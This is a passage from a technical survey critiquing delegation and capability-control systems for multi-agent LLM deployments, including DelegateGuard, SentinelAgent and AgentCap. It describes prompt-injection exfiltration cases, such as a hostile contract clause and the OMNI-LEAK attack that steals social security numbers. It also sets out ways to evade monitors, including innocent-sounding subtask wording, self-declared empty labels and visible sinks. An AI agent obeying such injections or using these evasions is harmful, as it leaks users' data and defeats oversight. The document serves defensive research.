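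To create a child grant g′ for another agent, the holder of g must satisfy five conditions:

1. p′ is the same as p or narrower.
2. L′ ⊆ L.
3. O′ ⊆ O.
4. S′ ⊆ S.
5. 0 ≤ d′ < d.

If the clause in the contract leads either agent to try to send the text to the outside address, the sink test blocks the message because the address is in neither grant. This works because the adapter lists each recipient as a separate sink. If it listed "email" as a single sink, the message would go out.

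If the orchestrator follows the clause and tries to give the worker access to the outside address, condition 4 blocks the grant, because a child cannot have a sink that its parent lacks. The worker cannot create any grants, since no d′ satisfies condition 5 when d is 0. The orchestrator could still give the worker the legal department as a sink, which formatting does not require. The conditions keep a child's grant within its parent's, but they do not make the orchestrator choose the smallest grant that the job needs.

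If the user cancels, the monitor marks the orchestrator's grant as revoked. When the worker then tries to put the finished page in the workspace, the holder, purpose, labels, operation and sink all match the worker's grant, but the action fails because an ancestor of that grant is revoked.

### Why no descendant can exceed the root

Let g₀ be the root grant and let g₁, g₂, … be a chain in which each grant is a child of the one before. The claim is that for every n, pₙ is the same as p₀ or narrower, Lₙ ⊆ L₀, Oₙ ⊆ O₀, Sₙ ⊆ S₀, and dₙ ≤ d₀ − n. The proof is by induction on n.

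The claim holds for n = 0 because the root is compared with itself. Suppose it holds for n. The monitor creates gₙ₊₁ only if Sₙ₊₁ ⊆ Sₙ, and Sₙ ⊆ S₀ by assumption, so Sₙ₊₁ ⊆ S₀. The same step works for labels and operations, and for purposes because "narrower than" is transitive. Depth is a whole number, and each handoff lowers it by at least 1, so dₙ₊₁ ≤ dₙ − 1 ≤ d₀ − (n + 1). This completes the induction. Since depth cannot go below zero, a chain contains at most d₀ handoffs.

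Any action the monitor allows under gₙ therefore has a purpose, labels, an operation and a sink that the root grant also allows. This limits authority as well as permissions. If the worker persuades the orchestrator to send mail, the orchestrator's own action must still fit the root grant, so a confused deputy can do no more than the root permits.

The proof assumes that every action passes through the monitor. According to Tran-Truong and colleagues, this includes tool calls, messages, memory writes, the creation of delegates and calls to external services, with network rules that stop workers from opening their own connections. The proof also covers only one root at a time. An agent that works for two users holds grants from two roots, and if the labels on the first user's data are lost, the data can leave under the second user's grant.

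### Revoking a subtree

Revoking a grant changes one bit, but it disables everything below that grant at once because the action test checks every ancestor. Grants elsewhere in the tree keep working. To drop only the formatting step, the orchestrator can revoke the worker's grant and keep its own.

seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of correctness, offers a precedent. A derived capability never has more rights than the original, and revoking a capability recursively removes everything derived from it. Recursive revocation is more urgent for agents, because a delegate may pick up a queued task long after the user has cancelled the job that produced it. However, revocation cannot recall a page that the worker has already sent. A derivation tree also gives each grant only one parent, so an agent that receives authority along several paths needs a further rule.

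### What a monitor can enforce

Tran-Truong and colleagues guarantee that no data-moving action executes unless an active chain of grants authorises it. They state this guarantee about traces, which are ordered records of what the agents did. A monitor can give this kind of guarantee. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a mechanism which watches a program and halts it can enforce only safety properties, which are policies for which every violation shows up at some finite point in a single run.

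Access control is a safety property, because any run that violates it contains a forbidden operation that the monitor can detect. The absence of information flow is not a safety property, because whether an output depends on a secret depends partly on what the output would have been in other runs, and the monitor observes only one. The monitor can still prevent a flow by enforcing a stricter policy, such as Schneider's example of barring a program from sending any message after it has read a file. That policy would keep the contract from leaking, but it would also prevent the orchestrator from delivering the summary.

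### Sinks that outsiders can see

DelegateGuard does not examine the payload, which leaves a gap when outsiders can see a legitimate sink. In one of its test workflows, code review, an agent works with embargoed material and posts comments on a public repository. The grant has to include the public comment as a sink because the agent's task requires posting there.

Proposition 1 of the paper generalises the problem to any monitor that bases its decisions on holder, purpose, labels, operations, sinks and the ancestry of grants, and ignores the content and volume of the payload. If an active chain authorises a sink that outsiders can observe, there is an execution in which the monitor lets arbitrary secret content out through that sink.

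The proof takes a harmless action (h, p, o, L, s) that the monitor permits and replaces the payload with the secret without changing the five listed values. The monitor's inputs are unchanged, so it permits this action too, and anyone watching s can read the secret.

The proof keeps L fixed, which is fair if the sender declares its own labels or if the secret already carries a label that the grant allows. But if trusted connectors (the components that fetch data from each source) assign labels that stay with the data, a secret from an unrelated source would carry a different label and the monitor could refuse it. "Arbitrary" is therefore too strong for that version of the system. The code-review problem remains, because an honest comment on embargoed code derives from the code and so carries the same label as a verbatim copy, and a grant that permits the comment also permits the copy.

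*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes an early case. A customer runs someone else's program on private data, and the program can encode that data in the bill, a copy of which has to go to the program's owner. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but to close it completely, the customer has to determine what goes into the bill. The equivalent for code review would be a fixed menu of verdicts such as "approve" and "request changes", which would leak very little but make the review much less useful.

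### Testing the monitor

Tran-Truong and colleagues wrote their own benchmark of five workflows, including email triage and code review. On 45 attacked cases, each paired with a benign control, DelegateGuard blocked every attack and allowed every control. They acknowledge that this is a conformance check. Each attack names a sink outside the grant or tries to expand a delegation, so any correct implementation of the test would block it. The same applies to a run over 517,401 emails from the Enron corpus. For every message, the monitor allowed a reply to the user and blocked a transmission to an external web address. The monitor never reads the messages, so this mostly shows that the software can handle the volume. Each decision takes one or two microseconds.

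A harder test used 26 attacks in six families. Two families involve requests for things the grant doesn't include. The other four stay within the grant by manipulating purpose strings, declaring an empty set of labels, passing a secret through shared memory to a second worker, or posting it to a visible sink. A leak counts only if the secret reaches a place the attacker can see. Two more sets, of five cases each, test cancellation and the use of a permitted sink for the wrong data.

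| Treatment | Leaks (of 26) | Benign tasks blocked (of 5) | Actions allowed after revocation (of 5) | Wrong data allowed to a permitted sink (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 18 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Static allowlist of sinks | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Label-flow control | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Output monitor | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DelegateGuard was little better at preventing leaks than a plain allowlist of permitted sinks. Both let through the same three attacks, all in code review. In a wider sweep of 93 attacks, DelegateGuard leaked in 9 and the allowlist in 12. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added three more workflows with visible sinks, DelegateGuard leaked in 36 of 84 attacks. It leaked in none once they modelled every legitimate sink as internal.

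Its advantage over the allowlist therefore comes from the last two columns. The revocation result is real, although an operator who emptied the allowlist whenever a user cancelled a job would get some of the same benefit. The result for wrong data is less certain, because the design has connectors assign the labels, but in the adaptive tests the monitor accepts whatever labels the untrusted agent declares. An agent that declares no labels passes the label test under any grant, since the empty set is a subset of every L. So if agents declare their own labels, the last column shows protection only against workers that label their data honestly. It is also odd that label-flow control allowed all five of these cases, since labels are meant to keep the wrong data from a sink. The test used a simple version, and Tran-Truong and colleagues say that a richer one could do better on visible sinks.

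The output monitor searches each transmission for a planted secret. It let nothing leak, but it blocked four of the five benign tasks because they legitimately send labelled data to the user or to an internal note. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining DelegateGuard with some control on content. Schneider's analysis shows that two monitors in tandem allow only what both allow, so DelegateGuard with this output monitor would leak nothing and still block the four benign tasks. A useful combination needs a content check that distinguishes proper disclosures from leaks, or a trusted step that explicitly declassifies the data.

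### Tests with language models in the loop

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested how often a model would attempt these actions by putting two small open models in the worker's position and having them propose actions as structured text, without making real calls. Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard blocked all the proposals.

In a longer study, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged free-form messages, were told when the monitor had refused an action, and could then revise their plan once. Combining the five workflows with three arrangements of agents and three channels gave 45 attacked runs and 45 benign ones. DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked from 38 without a monitor to nine, and all 45 benign tasks finished. Telling the model about a refusal did not reliably help. In one email attack, it tried the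 same forbidden transmission again.

All nine leaks were in code review, which had only nine attacked runs (three arrangements times three channels). The monitor therefore stopped every leak in the other four workflows and none in code review. The overall leak rate of 20% reflects the benchmark's mix of workflows more than the rate an operator should expect. It could have ranged from zero on a benchmark with no visible sinks to 100% on one made up entirely of code review.

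DelegateGuard records the channel for audit but ignores it when making a decision, so sending the fixed attacks through three channels tests the same decision three times. The channel can still affect what a language model proposes. Ignoring the channel is also a limit of the design, because the monitor cannot give the user's instruction more weight than a sentence in a tool result, as long as the action that follows is within the grant. If the contract's clause causes the orchestrator to change a figure in the summary, DelegateGuard will deliver the altered page to the user.

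All the models in these tests date from 2024, and the two in the studies above are small. A supporting check in the LangGraph framework included two larger models, with leak rates of 13% for Llama-3.3-70B and 20% for Qwen2.5-72B, again only through the code-review sink. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on stronger models. It reports 3,000 trials on each of five models from 2025, with an injection planted in a public database table. When a privileged user asked a harmless question, the injection told the database agent to fetch employees' social security numbers and have the orchestrator email them to the attacker. When the attacker did not know the database's structure, GPT-4.1 leaked about once in 34 to 56 runs, depending on the size of the database, GPT-4.1 mini leaked about once in 7 to 9, and Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked.

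These rates are far below those of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, but the attack is also harder because it has to get past several agents and reach exactly the right address. DelegateGuard's study without a monitor therefore probably overstates how often a stronger system would leak. The monitor would then bring less benefit than the study suggests, although it would still block the same things.

Naik and colleagues estimate that even one leak in 500 queries could expose a 100-person company within five days. When they paired Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator with GPT-4.1 mini as the database agent, the attack began to succeed, because the weaker model paraphrased the injection and the orchestrator no longer flagged it as suspicious. Even when Claude Sonnet 4 ran every agent, the attack occasionally succeeded if it asked for the data to be copied to the public table instead of emailed. For DelegateGuard,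 that table would be another visible sink, and a grant that included it would not stop the copy.

### Who writes the root grant

The induction proof shows that no grant can exceed the root grant, so a mistake in the root grant affects every agent below it. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this by keeping the monitor fixed and varying the adapter's output in eleven ways. With the narrowest grant sufficient for the task, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. When one external web address was added "for convenience", 30 succeeded, and the 15 that still failed were all attempts to act after revocation.

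Other mistakes reduce availability instead. A missing "transmit" operation blocked all 45 benign controls. So did an overly broad purpose, although one would expect it to cover the narrower purposes under it. Extra labels, operations or depth made no difference, but this does not show that they are harmless, because every attack in the set needed an outside sink to succeed.

Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, derive the root grant from the user's own words. An encoder, which is a small model, turns the user's query and every privilege in the system into vectors in the same space. The identity service then picks at most k of the privileges nearest the query, limited to those the user holds, and writes them into a macaroon, which agents can narrow. This happens before any agent starts work, so a clause in a contract that the orchestrator fetches later cannot influence the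 choice. Veski and colleagues report a perfect set of privileges for over 90% of queries, in under 20 milliseconds, on systems with more than 3,100 endpoints. For the remaining queries, the agents start with the wrong grant, and narrowing it cannot add a missing privilege.

The errors can be more frequent than that. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a classifier to predict permissions from task descriptions at a fictional company and tested it on 100 new tasks. RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned 355-million-parameter model, granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, granted too much in 42% and too little in 11%. Even with stricter thresholds for RoBERTa-large, two permissions, reading databases and sending external email, made up about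 half of the remaining risk, weighted by severity. Granting the email permission unnecessarily is the same kind of mistake as allowing the convenient web address that let 30 attacks through.

Noyan found that a fixed list of allowed recipients for external email improved the classifier's precision and reduced the share of tasks with a missing permission from 21% to 18%. He warns that an attacker who can influence the task description can make the classifier grant too much, which might happen if the user pastes part of the contract into her request.

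Tran-Truong and colleagues want a person to confirm any new external sink and the monitor to block unlabelled data from being sent outside by default. The adapter has to write the confirmation request from the grant's fields, because an agent could leave out a recipient if it wrote the request, as in the blind-copy example.

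## SentinelAgent's Delegation Chain Calculus: checking intent as well as scope

DelegateGuard's monitor can compare one purpose string with another, but it cannot determine whether an action serves the purpose. This weakness predates language-model agents. According to *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015), access policies usually treat purposes as identifiers with no meaning attached.

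Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, tries to check the purpose itself. The system, which dates from April 2026 and is meant for US federal agencies, compares the wording of each subtask with the user's original request and refuses the delegation if the two seem to conflict. Patil calls the underlying model the Delegation Chain Calculus. (An unrelated system has the same name: *SentinelAgent* (2025) describes a monitor that uses a language model to look for anomalies in a graph of agents' interactions.)

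### The token and the chain

Agents in this system cannot write their own grants. They apply to a Delegation Authority Service, about 350 lines of ordinary code, which signs a token if the request passes its checks:

τ = (id, src, dst, σ, ι, π, hₚ, t_exp, sig)

Here src delegates to dst. The scope σ is the set of permitted actions. The intent ι is the text of the task and a vector representing its meaning. The policy constraints π are a set of controls from NIST SP 800-53, a US government security catalogue. The token also holds a hash of its parent (hₚ), an expiry time and the service's signature.

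A chain starts with a token from a human user, and the recipient of each token is the source of the next. Because each token contains its parent's hash, altering one breaks every link after it.

The first token's scope comes from the user's role rather than her task, so a chain can start with far more authority than the task needs. That authority narrows only if the agents ask for less. Signing and verifying also use the same secret key, so an agency that wanted to verify tokens itself would need the key and could then forge them.

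### Seven properties

| Property | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| P1, authority | σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ | An agent cannot pass on actions it did not receive |
| P2, intent | I₀ and Iⱼ do not contradict each other | The subtask does not conflict with the user's request |
| P3, policy | π₀ ⊆ πⱼ | The original constraints stay attached at every step |
| P4, forensics | follow hₚ from τⱼ back to τ₀ | An auditor can recover the chain behind any action |
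| P5, containment | B(i) ≤ R × h | Only so many unauthorised actions can follow the detection of a violation |
| P6, calls | calls(Aⱼ) ⊆ Mⱼ | An agent makes only the calls on its list |
| P7, output | output(Aⱼ) ⊆ permitted types | An agent returns only permitted kinds of output |

The service enforces P1 and P3 by comparing sets before it signs, and P1 then extends to the whole chain by the same induction as in DelegateGuard. P4 follows from the hashes. The service enforces P5 by revoking a token and all its descendants. A proxy enforces P6 by checking every call to another program against the manifest M, a list of permitted operations that the token carries. A validator enforces P7 by checking the type of whatever is returned. Patil calls these six properties deterministic because fixed code can decide them. P2 depends on a small language model's classification of a pair of sentences, so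 it holds only with some probability.

P3 ensures that the name of a privacy control reaches the last agent, but not that the agent complies with the control. The policy engine still has to enforce it.

### One delegation, from request to result

In Patil's example, a citizen applies for disability benefits. The service issues a root token with two actions, "read records" and "query eligibility", and a manifest with one operation for each. The intake agent then asks to delegate "read records" to a records agent.

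Before signing, the service checks that the records agent is registered, the requested scope fits within the parent's, the parent token is still valid, the policy constraints are intact and the subtask's text passes the intent check. It then issues a token with the narrower scope and a manifest cut down to match.

The records agent tries to send data to an external address. The proxy blocks the call because it is not in the manifest. The agent then makes the permitted records query, but produces output tagged "demographic profile". The validator blocks that output because the token permits only record data, summaries and counts.

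The manifest lists the method and address of each operation, but not the arguments. The records agent could therefore look up a different citizen, and the proxy would let the call through. The output check relies on tags, so if an agent can choose its own, it can label the demographic profile a "summary". The paper also describes the validator in two incompatible ways. In the definition, the validator blocks every type not on the permitted list, but in the protocol it blocks only types on a prohibited list, which would let an invented tag through.

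Patil opens with a harder case. An agent recommends denying benefits because some agent in the chain misread a lab value, and Patil asks at which step the misreading happened. P4 shows who delegated to whom, but it does not locate the misreading, because "eligibility result" is a permitted output type regardless of the reasoning that produced it.

### How the service judges intent

The intent check has three layers. The first rejects any subtask description that contains a listed malicious term, such as "exfiltrate" or "by race".

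The second uses natural language inference, in which a model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or neither. The service gives the model a premise stating that an agent is authorised to pursue the user's goal and performs only tasks that support it, and a hypothesis stating that the agent is now performing the subtask. This framing cut false alarms from 18.0% to 2.0%. Patil calls P2 "intent entailment preservation", but a verdict of "neither" also passes, so the subtask does not have to follow from the goal.

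The third layer corrects the model's tendency to label a change of topic as a contradiction. If the verdict is "contradiction" but the description contains a harmless workflow word, such as "verify", "calculate" or "generate", and contains no malicious term, the service changes the verdict to neutral.

This override makes the check easy to defeat, because any description that includes a harmless word and avoids the malicious ones will pass, however the model classifies it. In the contract job, the clause might lead the orchestrator to describe the worker's task as "verify the layout and deliver the finished agreement to the counterparty's document service". This description contains "verify" and none of the malicious terms Patil gives as examples.

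An attacker can get a delegation approved by finding wording that the service classifies as harmless. Patil describes the service as immune to prompt injection because it never treats text as instructions, but that only prevents attackers from ordering it to approve a delegation.

### What the tests measured

Patil's benchmark, DelegationBench v4, has 516 scenarios, 150 attacks and 366 benign. The full system caught every attack and blocked nothing benign. The list of permitted calls alone caught 130 attacks, and the output check caught the other 20. With an off-the-shelf model, the intent check caught 20 attacks, the same number as the benchmark's attacks with obvious keywords, but the list of permitted calls also caught those. Checking intent therefore added nothing to detection on this benchmark, which Patil largely accepts. Its benefit is that it lets the service refuse a token before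 the agent makes any call.

The benchmark could hardly have shown more, because Patil designed each attack category so that P2, P6 or P7 could catch it. It includes no attack that combines a permitted call, a permitted output type and innocent wording. Patil acknowledges that such an attack would succeed, and it is the one case where only a check on intent could help. The reported 95% confidence interval for detection, 97.5% to 100%, wrongly treats the 150 attacks as a sample from a wider population.

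In further tests, SentinelAgent blocked all 119 attacks, including disguised file paths, altered request methods and delegations written by GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. These are reasonable tests of the proxy's code, but they provide little evidence about intent.

On government delegation text, the off-the-shelf inference model detected 1.7% of malicious subtasks. Fine-tuning on 190 examples raised this to 88.3% (±8.5 points) in five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the examples and tests on the rest. The percentages are consistent with a set of 60 malicious and 130 benign examples, with one detection before fine-tuning and 53 after. False alarms rose to 12.3%, and Patil relies on the override to bring them back to zero. But the override can also cancel correct alarms, so the full intent check may detect less than 88.3% of malicious subtasks.

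The paper nevertheless lists 88.3% detection with no false alarms for the fine-tuned intent check in its results for the 516 scenarios. This figure cannot come from counting detections among the 150 attacks, since 132 detections would be 88.0% and 133 would be 88.7%. It seems to have been carried over from the cross-validation results.

The intent check caught 3 of 23 attacks (13%) when attackers carefully paraphrased their intentions. With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 32%. Patil does not say whether this test used the fine-tuned model, so we cannot tell how much of the gain from fine-tuning remains when attackers paraphrase.

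### What the theorems establish

Patil acknowledges that the properties hold "by construction", because the service enforces them, and are not derived mathematically independently of the implementation. The paper compares this to type safety, which depends on a correct compiler. The comparison is generous, because type safety is a theorem about a language that can be proved before a compiler exists, and the calculus has no such theorem.

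The best formal evidence comes from model checking. Patil wrote the six deterministic properties in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used a model checker to explore every reachable state. The larger of two configurations had 2,744,789 states, and none violated a property. This is good evidence that the design is consistent at that size, but it does not cover the Python code or the assumption that every call passes through the proxy.

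For P2, Patil bounds the probability that a malicious subtask passes by (1 − precision of the inference model) × (1 − precision of the keyword filter). Precision is the wrong quantity because it doesn't measure how many attacks a layer misses. If a filter flags only one of a thousand attacks and raises no false alarms, its precision is perfect and the bound is zero, even though 999 attacks got past the filter. The bound should use each layer's miss rate, with an argument that the layers fail independently and some allowance for the override.

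The containment bound, B, has a different problem, which is that its units are wrong. R is 0 for high-risk tools, h for medium-risk ones and infinite for low-risk ones, where h is the interval at which agents check for revocation. For a medium-risk tool the bound is therefore h × h, a squared time, but B is supposed to be a number of actions. A 30-second interval gives 900 when measured in seconds and 0.25 when measured in minutes. The argument below the formula correctly uses h × throughput. At two calls a second, an agent could make 60 calls before it learned of the revocation. Calls made with any descendants of the revoked token add to that total.

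Even the corrected bound starts only when someone detects the violation. Formatting documents counts as low-risk, so in the contract job nothing would limit how long the worker kept formatting after the user cancelled.

Patil also presents four "meta-theorems", which rest largely on enumerating cases in a small model:

- **Minimality.** For each property there is an attack that succeeds only when that property is missing. The attack for P2 is a paraphrase, so the proof assumes an intent check that reliably catches paraphrases.
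- **Graceful degradation.** An attacker who evades one property gains at most one of the 11 actions in the model. The fraction 1/11 depends on how many actions the model has, and it does not measure harm, since one action might export a whole database.
- **Defence in depth.** There are 126 ways to evade between one and six of the properties, and in each case at least one remains. That is true of any seven properties. If the remaining one is P4, the attacker can do anything as long as the system records who authorised it.
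- **Composition.** Chains that share no data, or only read it, keep their properties when they run together. Chains that write to shared data need a notification that triggers new checks. In 50 test scenarios, 45 were safe without it and all 50 with it.

The proof for defence in depth also wrongly takes the intersection of what each evasion allows, which would mean that an attacker who defeated more checks could do less. An attacker who evades both P6 and P7 can make unlisted calls and return unlisted outputs, so the proof should use at least the union.

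### Whether this is a calculus

Patil abbreviates the Delegation Chain Calculus to DCC, the same abbreviation used for the older Dependency Core Calculus. Abadi and others introduced the older calculus in 1999 to track how one part of a program influences another, and *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) still calls it DCC. In *Access Control in a Core Calculus of Dependency*, Abadi (2006) discovered that the older DCC is also a model of access control. It shows what a calculus in the strict sense contains.

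It has a grammar of statements:

s ::= true | (s ∨ s) | (s ∧ s) | (s → s) | A says s

It also has a fixed set of inference rules. Under the distinctive one, if A says s, and t follows from s, one may conclude t only if t is "protected" at A's level, which in the simplest case means that t is attributed to A or to someone less trusted. A proof is a small program, which a reference monitor can verify by checking its types. Abadi proves a limit on how far one principal's statements can influence another's.

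In the contract job, a mail gate might have the policy (User says Do(send)) → Do(send). The drafter's clause establishes only "Drafter says Do(send)". We can't derive "User says Do(send)" from that, however the drafter words the clause, unless the gate's policies or the user's own statements connect the drafter to the user.

SentinelAgent has no grammar of statements and no inference rules for deriving such a result. One could write a rule for issuing tokens, and the TLA+ specification probably comes close, but the paper's arguments concern the service's checks, not derivations. The Delegation Chain Calculus is a calculus only in the looser sense of a list of properties that a running system checks.

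### Can a program check intent?

Checking intent is worth trying because scope cannot separate a proper use from an improper one. An agent permitted to query records can do so to decide eligibility or to profile applicants by race, and the calls may be identical.

Some of these cases only need a finer scope. If the token named the applicant, the proxy could stop the records agent from opening another citizen's file. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds prohibited combinations of actions to a scope, and delegating agents can add to these prohibitions but not remove them. But if "send" is a single action type, a ban on reading and then sending also stops the proper delivery, which is the same drawback that Schneider's example policy has.

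The remaining case is the same call made for a different purpose. Patil argues that no deterministic algorithm can classify intent without error unless the input is restricted to a formal grammar. Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what an arbitrary program computes. Patil concedes that this is an analogy, not a reduction. The analogy is weak because there are only finitely many task descriptions under 500 words, so an impractically large table could classify them all if each had one right answer.

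The second part of the argument shows that they do not. Patil lists eight descriptions that each have an innocent and a malicious reading. For example, "Assess applicant records for potential program ineligibility" could describe a legitimate review or a plan for discriminatory denials. A deterministic check whose only input is the sentence must give both cases the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong.

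This argument is sound, but it does not support a probabilistic check either. If a check rejects the sentence with probability p, it wrongly rejects the legitimate review with probability p and wrongly accepts the discriminatory plan with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A formal grammar would not help, because "query record 17" is already precise and still compatible with both purposes. Distinguishing the two purposes requires context that the sentence does not contain.

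Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, work out what an auditor can learn from context. They define an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. The auditor models the environment as a set of states and actions, with a reward r for how well each action serves the purpose. A strategy that picks action a in state q has the value

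V(q) = r(q, a) + γ Σ t(q, a)(q′) V(q′)

where the sum runs over possible next states q′, t gives their probabilities, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If no optimal strategy without redundant steps includes an action, the action was not for that purpose.

In their example, a physician sends a patient's record to his own private practice, which analyses X-rays. If he sends it before adding the X-ray, the transfer cannot have been for treatment. If he sends it afterwards, the auditor may be unable to tell treatment from profit. An auditor can therefore sometimes prove misuse, but can never confirm that the purpose was proper. In the contract job, laying out a one-page summary does not require the full contract, so a gate with a model of the task could block the agent from sending the contract to a formatting service without having to read the agent's explanation. However, someone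 has to build that model, and language-model agents often take pointless steps without any bad purpose.

SentinelAgent's method can be criticised for relying on evidence from the agent it is meant to check. The delegating agent writes the subtask description, perhaps after reading a hostile contract, and the worker need not follow that description. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that each authorisation decision should combine a record of who delegated authority to whom with a record of where the content behind the action came from. SentinelAgent's token contains only the delegation record.

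A better input is the user's request, captured before any agent can reword it. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025), a trusted proxy between the user and the agent records the request, and GPT-4o then judges whether each tool the agent requests suits the task. On the paper's own test set, accuracy was 96% for tasks that needed one tool, 86% for two and 72% for three. As tasks needed more tools, most of the added errors were refusals of necessary ones. The unsuitable tools in these tests were chosen at random, so the figures do not measure accuracy against an attacker.

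In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a language model only once per task at each server, to translate the user's request into the exact call the server should expect. If the user asks to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account, Chase's server derives a transfer to Citi of that balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase's server accepts a payment of $100 but refers one of $101 back to the user. Ordinary code makes these comparisons, so instructions in later text cannot influence them.

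On a benchmark that Sharma and colleagues built, the method accepted all 100 benign tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which changed arguments, swapped tools or skipped conditions. The researchers assume that the request is unambiguous, that the user reviews it carefully and that the translation is correct. They expect most translation errors to lead to unnecessary questions for the user rather than breaches, because the server rejects anything it did not derive.

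This works well for payments because the correct amount can be calculated. In the contract job, the server could derive that the page must go to the legal department, but it could not derive the words on the page from "summarise the contract". A summary with a figure altered by the hostile clause would match the expected call as well as an accurate one.

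## AgentCap and Trust-Gated Capability Control: permissions that depend on a trust score

DelegateGuard's action test does not depend on an agent's past behaviour. If the monitor refuses to let the worker send the contract to the outside address, it still applies the same test to the worker's later requests, even a tenth attempt to send the contract. *AgentCap* (November 2026) and *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (October 2026) describe systems that keep numerical trust scores for each agent, lower them after bad conduct, and withhold capabilities when the scores are too low. The difference in how the systems use these scores matters more than the formulas. In AgentCap, the score is one of seven conditions that a request must meet, while in Trust-Gated Capability Control, scores are the whole test.

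### The trust-vulnerability paradox

In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) named the paradox that motivates Trust-Gated Capability Control. When agents trust one another more, they complete more tasks but also disclose more than they should.

In their experiments, one agent held secrets, such as the password to a gold warehouse, and another asked it for help. They ran 1,488 conversations across 19 fictional scenarios and three trust levels, labelled 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The scenario prompts set the level in words, for example by telling the first agent that it trusts an employee called Jay very much, or not at all. A conversation counted as over-exposure if the final output contained anything beyond the minimum that the task needed. Under the AgentScope framework, the rates were:

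| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The average rate rises with trust for every model, though in some individual scenarios the rate falls as trust rises. The framework also made a large difference. DeepSeek's rate at the lowest trust level was 0.12 under AgentScope and 0.379 under AutoGen.

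Some of the disclosures may not have been mistakes. In one scenario, the manager's prompt forbids sharing the warehouse password with anyone, but the warehouse is on fire, the manager cannot move the gold alone, and the company faces bankruptcy if the gold stays inside. When Jay asks for the password, a manager who trusts him very much has a good reason to break the rule.

The evidence that trust improves task success is weak. Xu and colleagues report success rates of 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71 for Llama-3-8B, but these are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite plots over-exposure. The "authorization drift" they report is only the variance of over-exposure across the three trust levels. They had disabled all tools, so no agent gained a permission.

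### What an AgentCap token contains

AgentCap places a wrapper between the agent and its tools. For each proposed call, the wrapper asks a policy engine for a signed token:

τ = (j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ)

The token has an identifier j and names the agent u, action a, resource r, declared intent i and session s. It records the agent's trust score θ at issue, the issue time q, the expiry time e and the budget b of allowed calls. P lists the capabilities the agent must already hold, G lists groups of capabilities it may not combine, and ρ points to the audit record. The engine signs tokens with a private key, so a gateway can verify them without being able to forge them. SentinelAgent uses a shared key, so anyone who can verify its tokens can also forge them.

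The engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. The agent is not sandboxed, meaning cut off from all capabilities.
2. The requested capability is in the catalogue.
3. Sensitive arguments come from acceptable sources.
4. The policy permits the declared intent for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score reaches the capability's threshold.
6. The agent holds valid tokens for every prerequisite in the same session.
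7. The new token would not create a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds in the session.

In the sample banking policy, an agent needs a trust score of at least 0.8 and a valid token for reading the balance before it can get a token to send money. The token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. Prerequisites and forbidden combinations can conflict, so AgentCap includes an analyser that checks a policy before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the analyser found that no agent could ever obtain the capability to delete a customer.

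Condition 4 adds little against an attacker, because the model declares its own intent. An agent that has followed an injected instruction can still declare "pay_bill". *KAIJU* (2026), which describes another gate for agents' tool calls, argues that a gate is ineffective if the model can set its own intent, and instead takes the intent from the deployment's configuration or an authenticated caller. Calling AgentCap as a whole ineffective would be too harsh, since it has six other conditions.

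An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session if the policy allows delegation between their types. The child token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

where d is the number of further handoffs allowed. Budget, lifetime and depth therefore cannot grow along a chain, by the same induction as for DelegateGuard. But because the resource has to stay the same, an orchestrator with a token for a whole folder cannot give the worker a token for one summary in it. The inequality for budgets also compares each child only with its parent, so by itself it does not stop several children from each receiving the full budget.

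When a worker presents a delegated token, the gateway checks every signature in the chain, the limits at each link and whether anyone has revoked a link. The paper does not list the worker's own trust score among these checks. A worker whose score is too low to get a token directly might therefore still use one delegated by the orchestrator, unless its score has fallen far enough to trigger revocation.

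### Checking where an argument came from

ScopeGate compares a recipient with a fixed list. AgentCap's third condition instead checks where the agent got the recipient. The policy marks certain arguments as sensitive and certain sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction and selected fields in the firm's own applications. Free text that the agent retrieves is untrusted. AgentCap records which values each source supplied and rejects a sensitive argument if only untrusted sources supplied its value.

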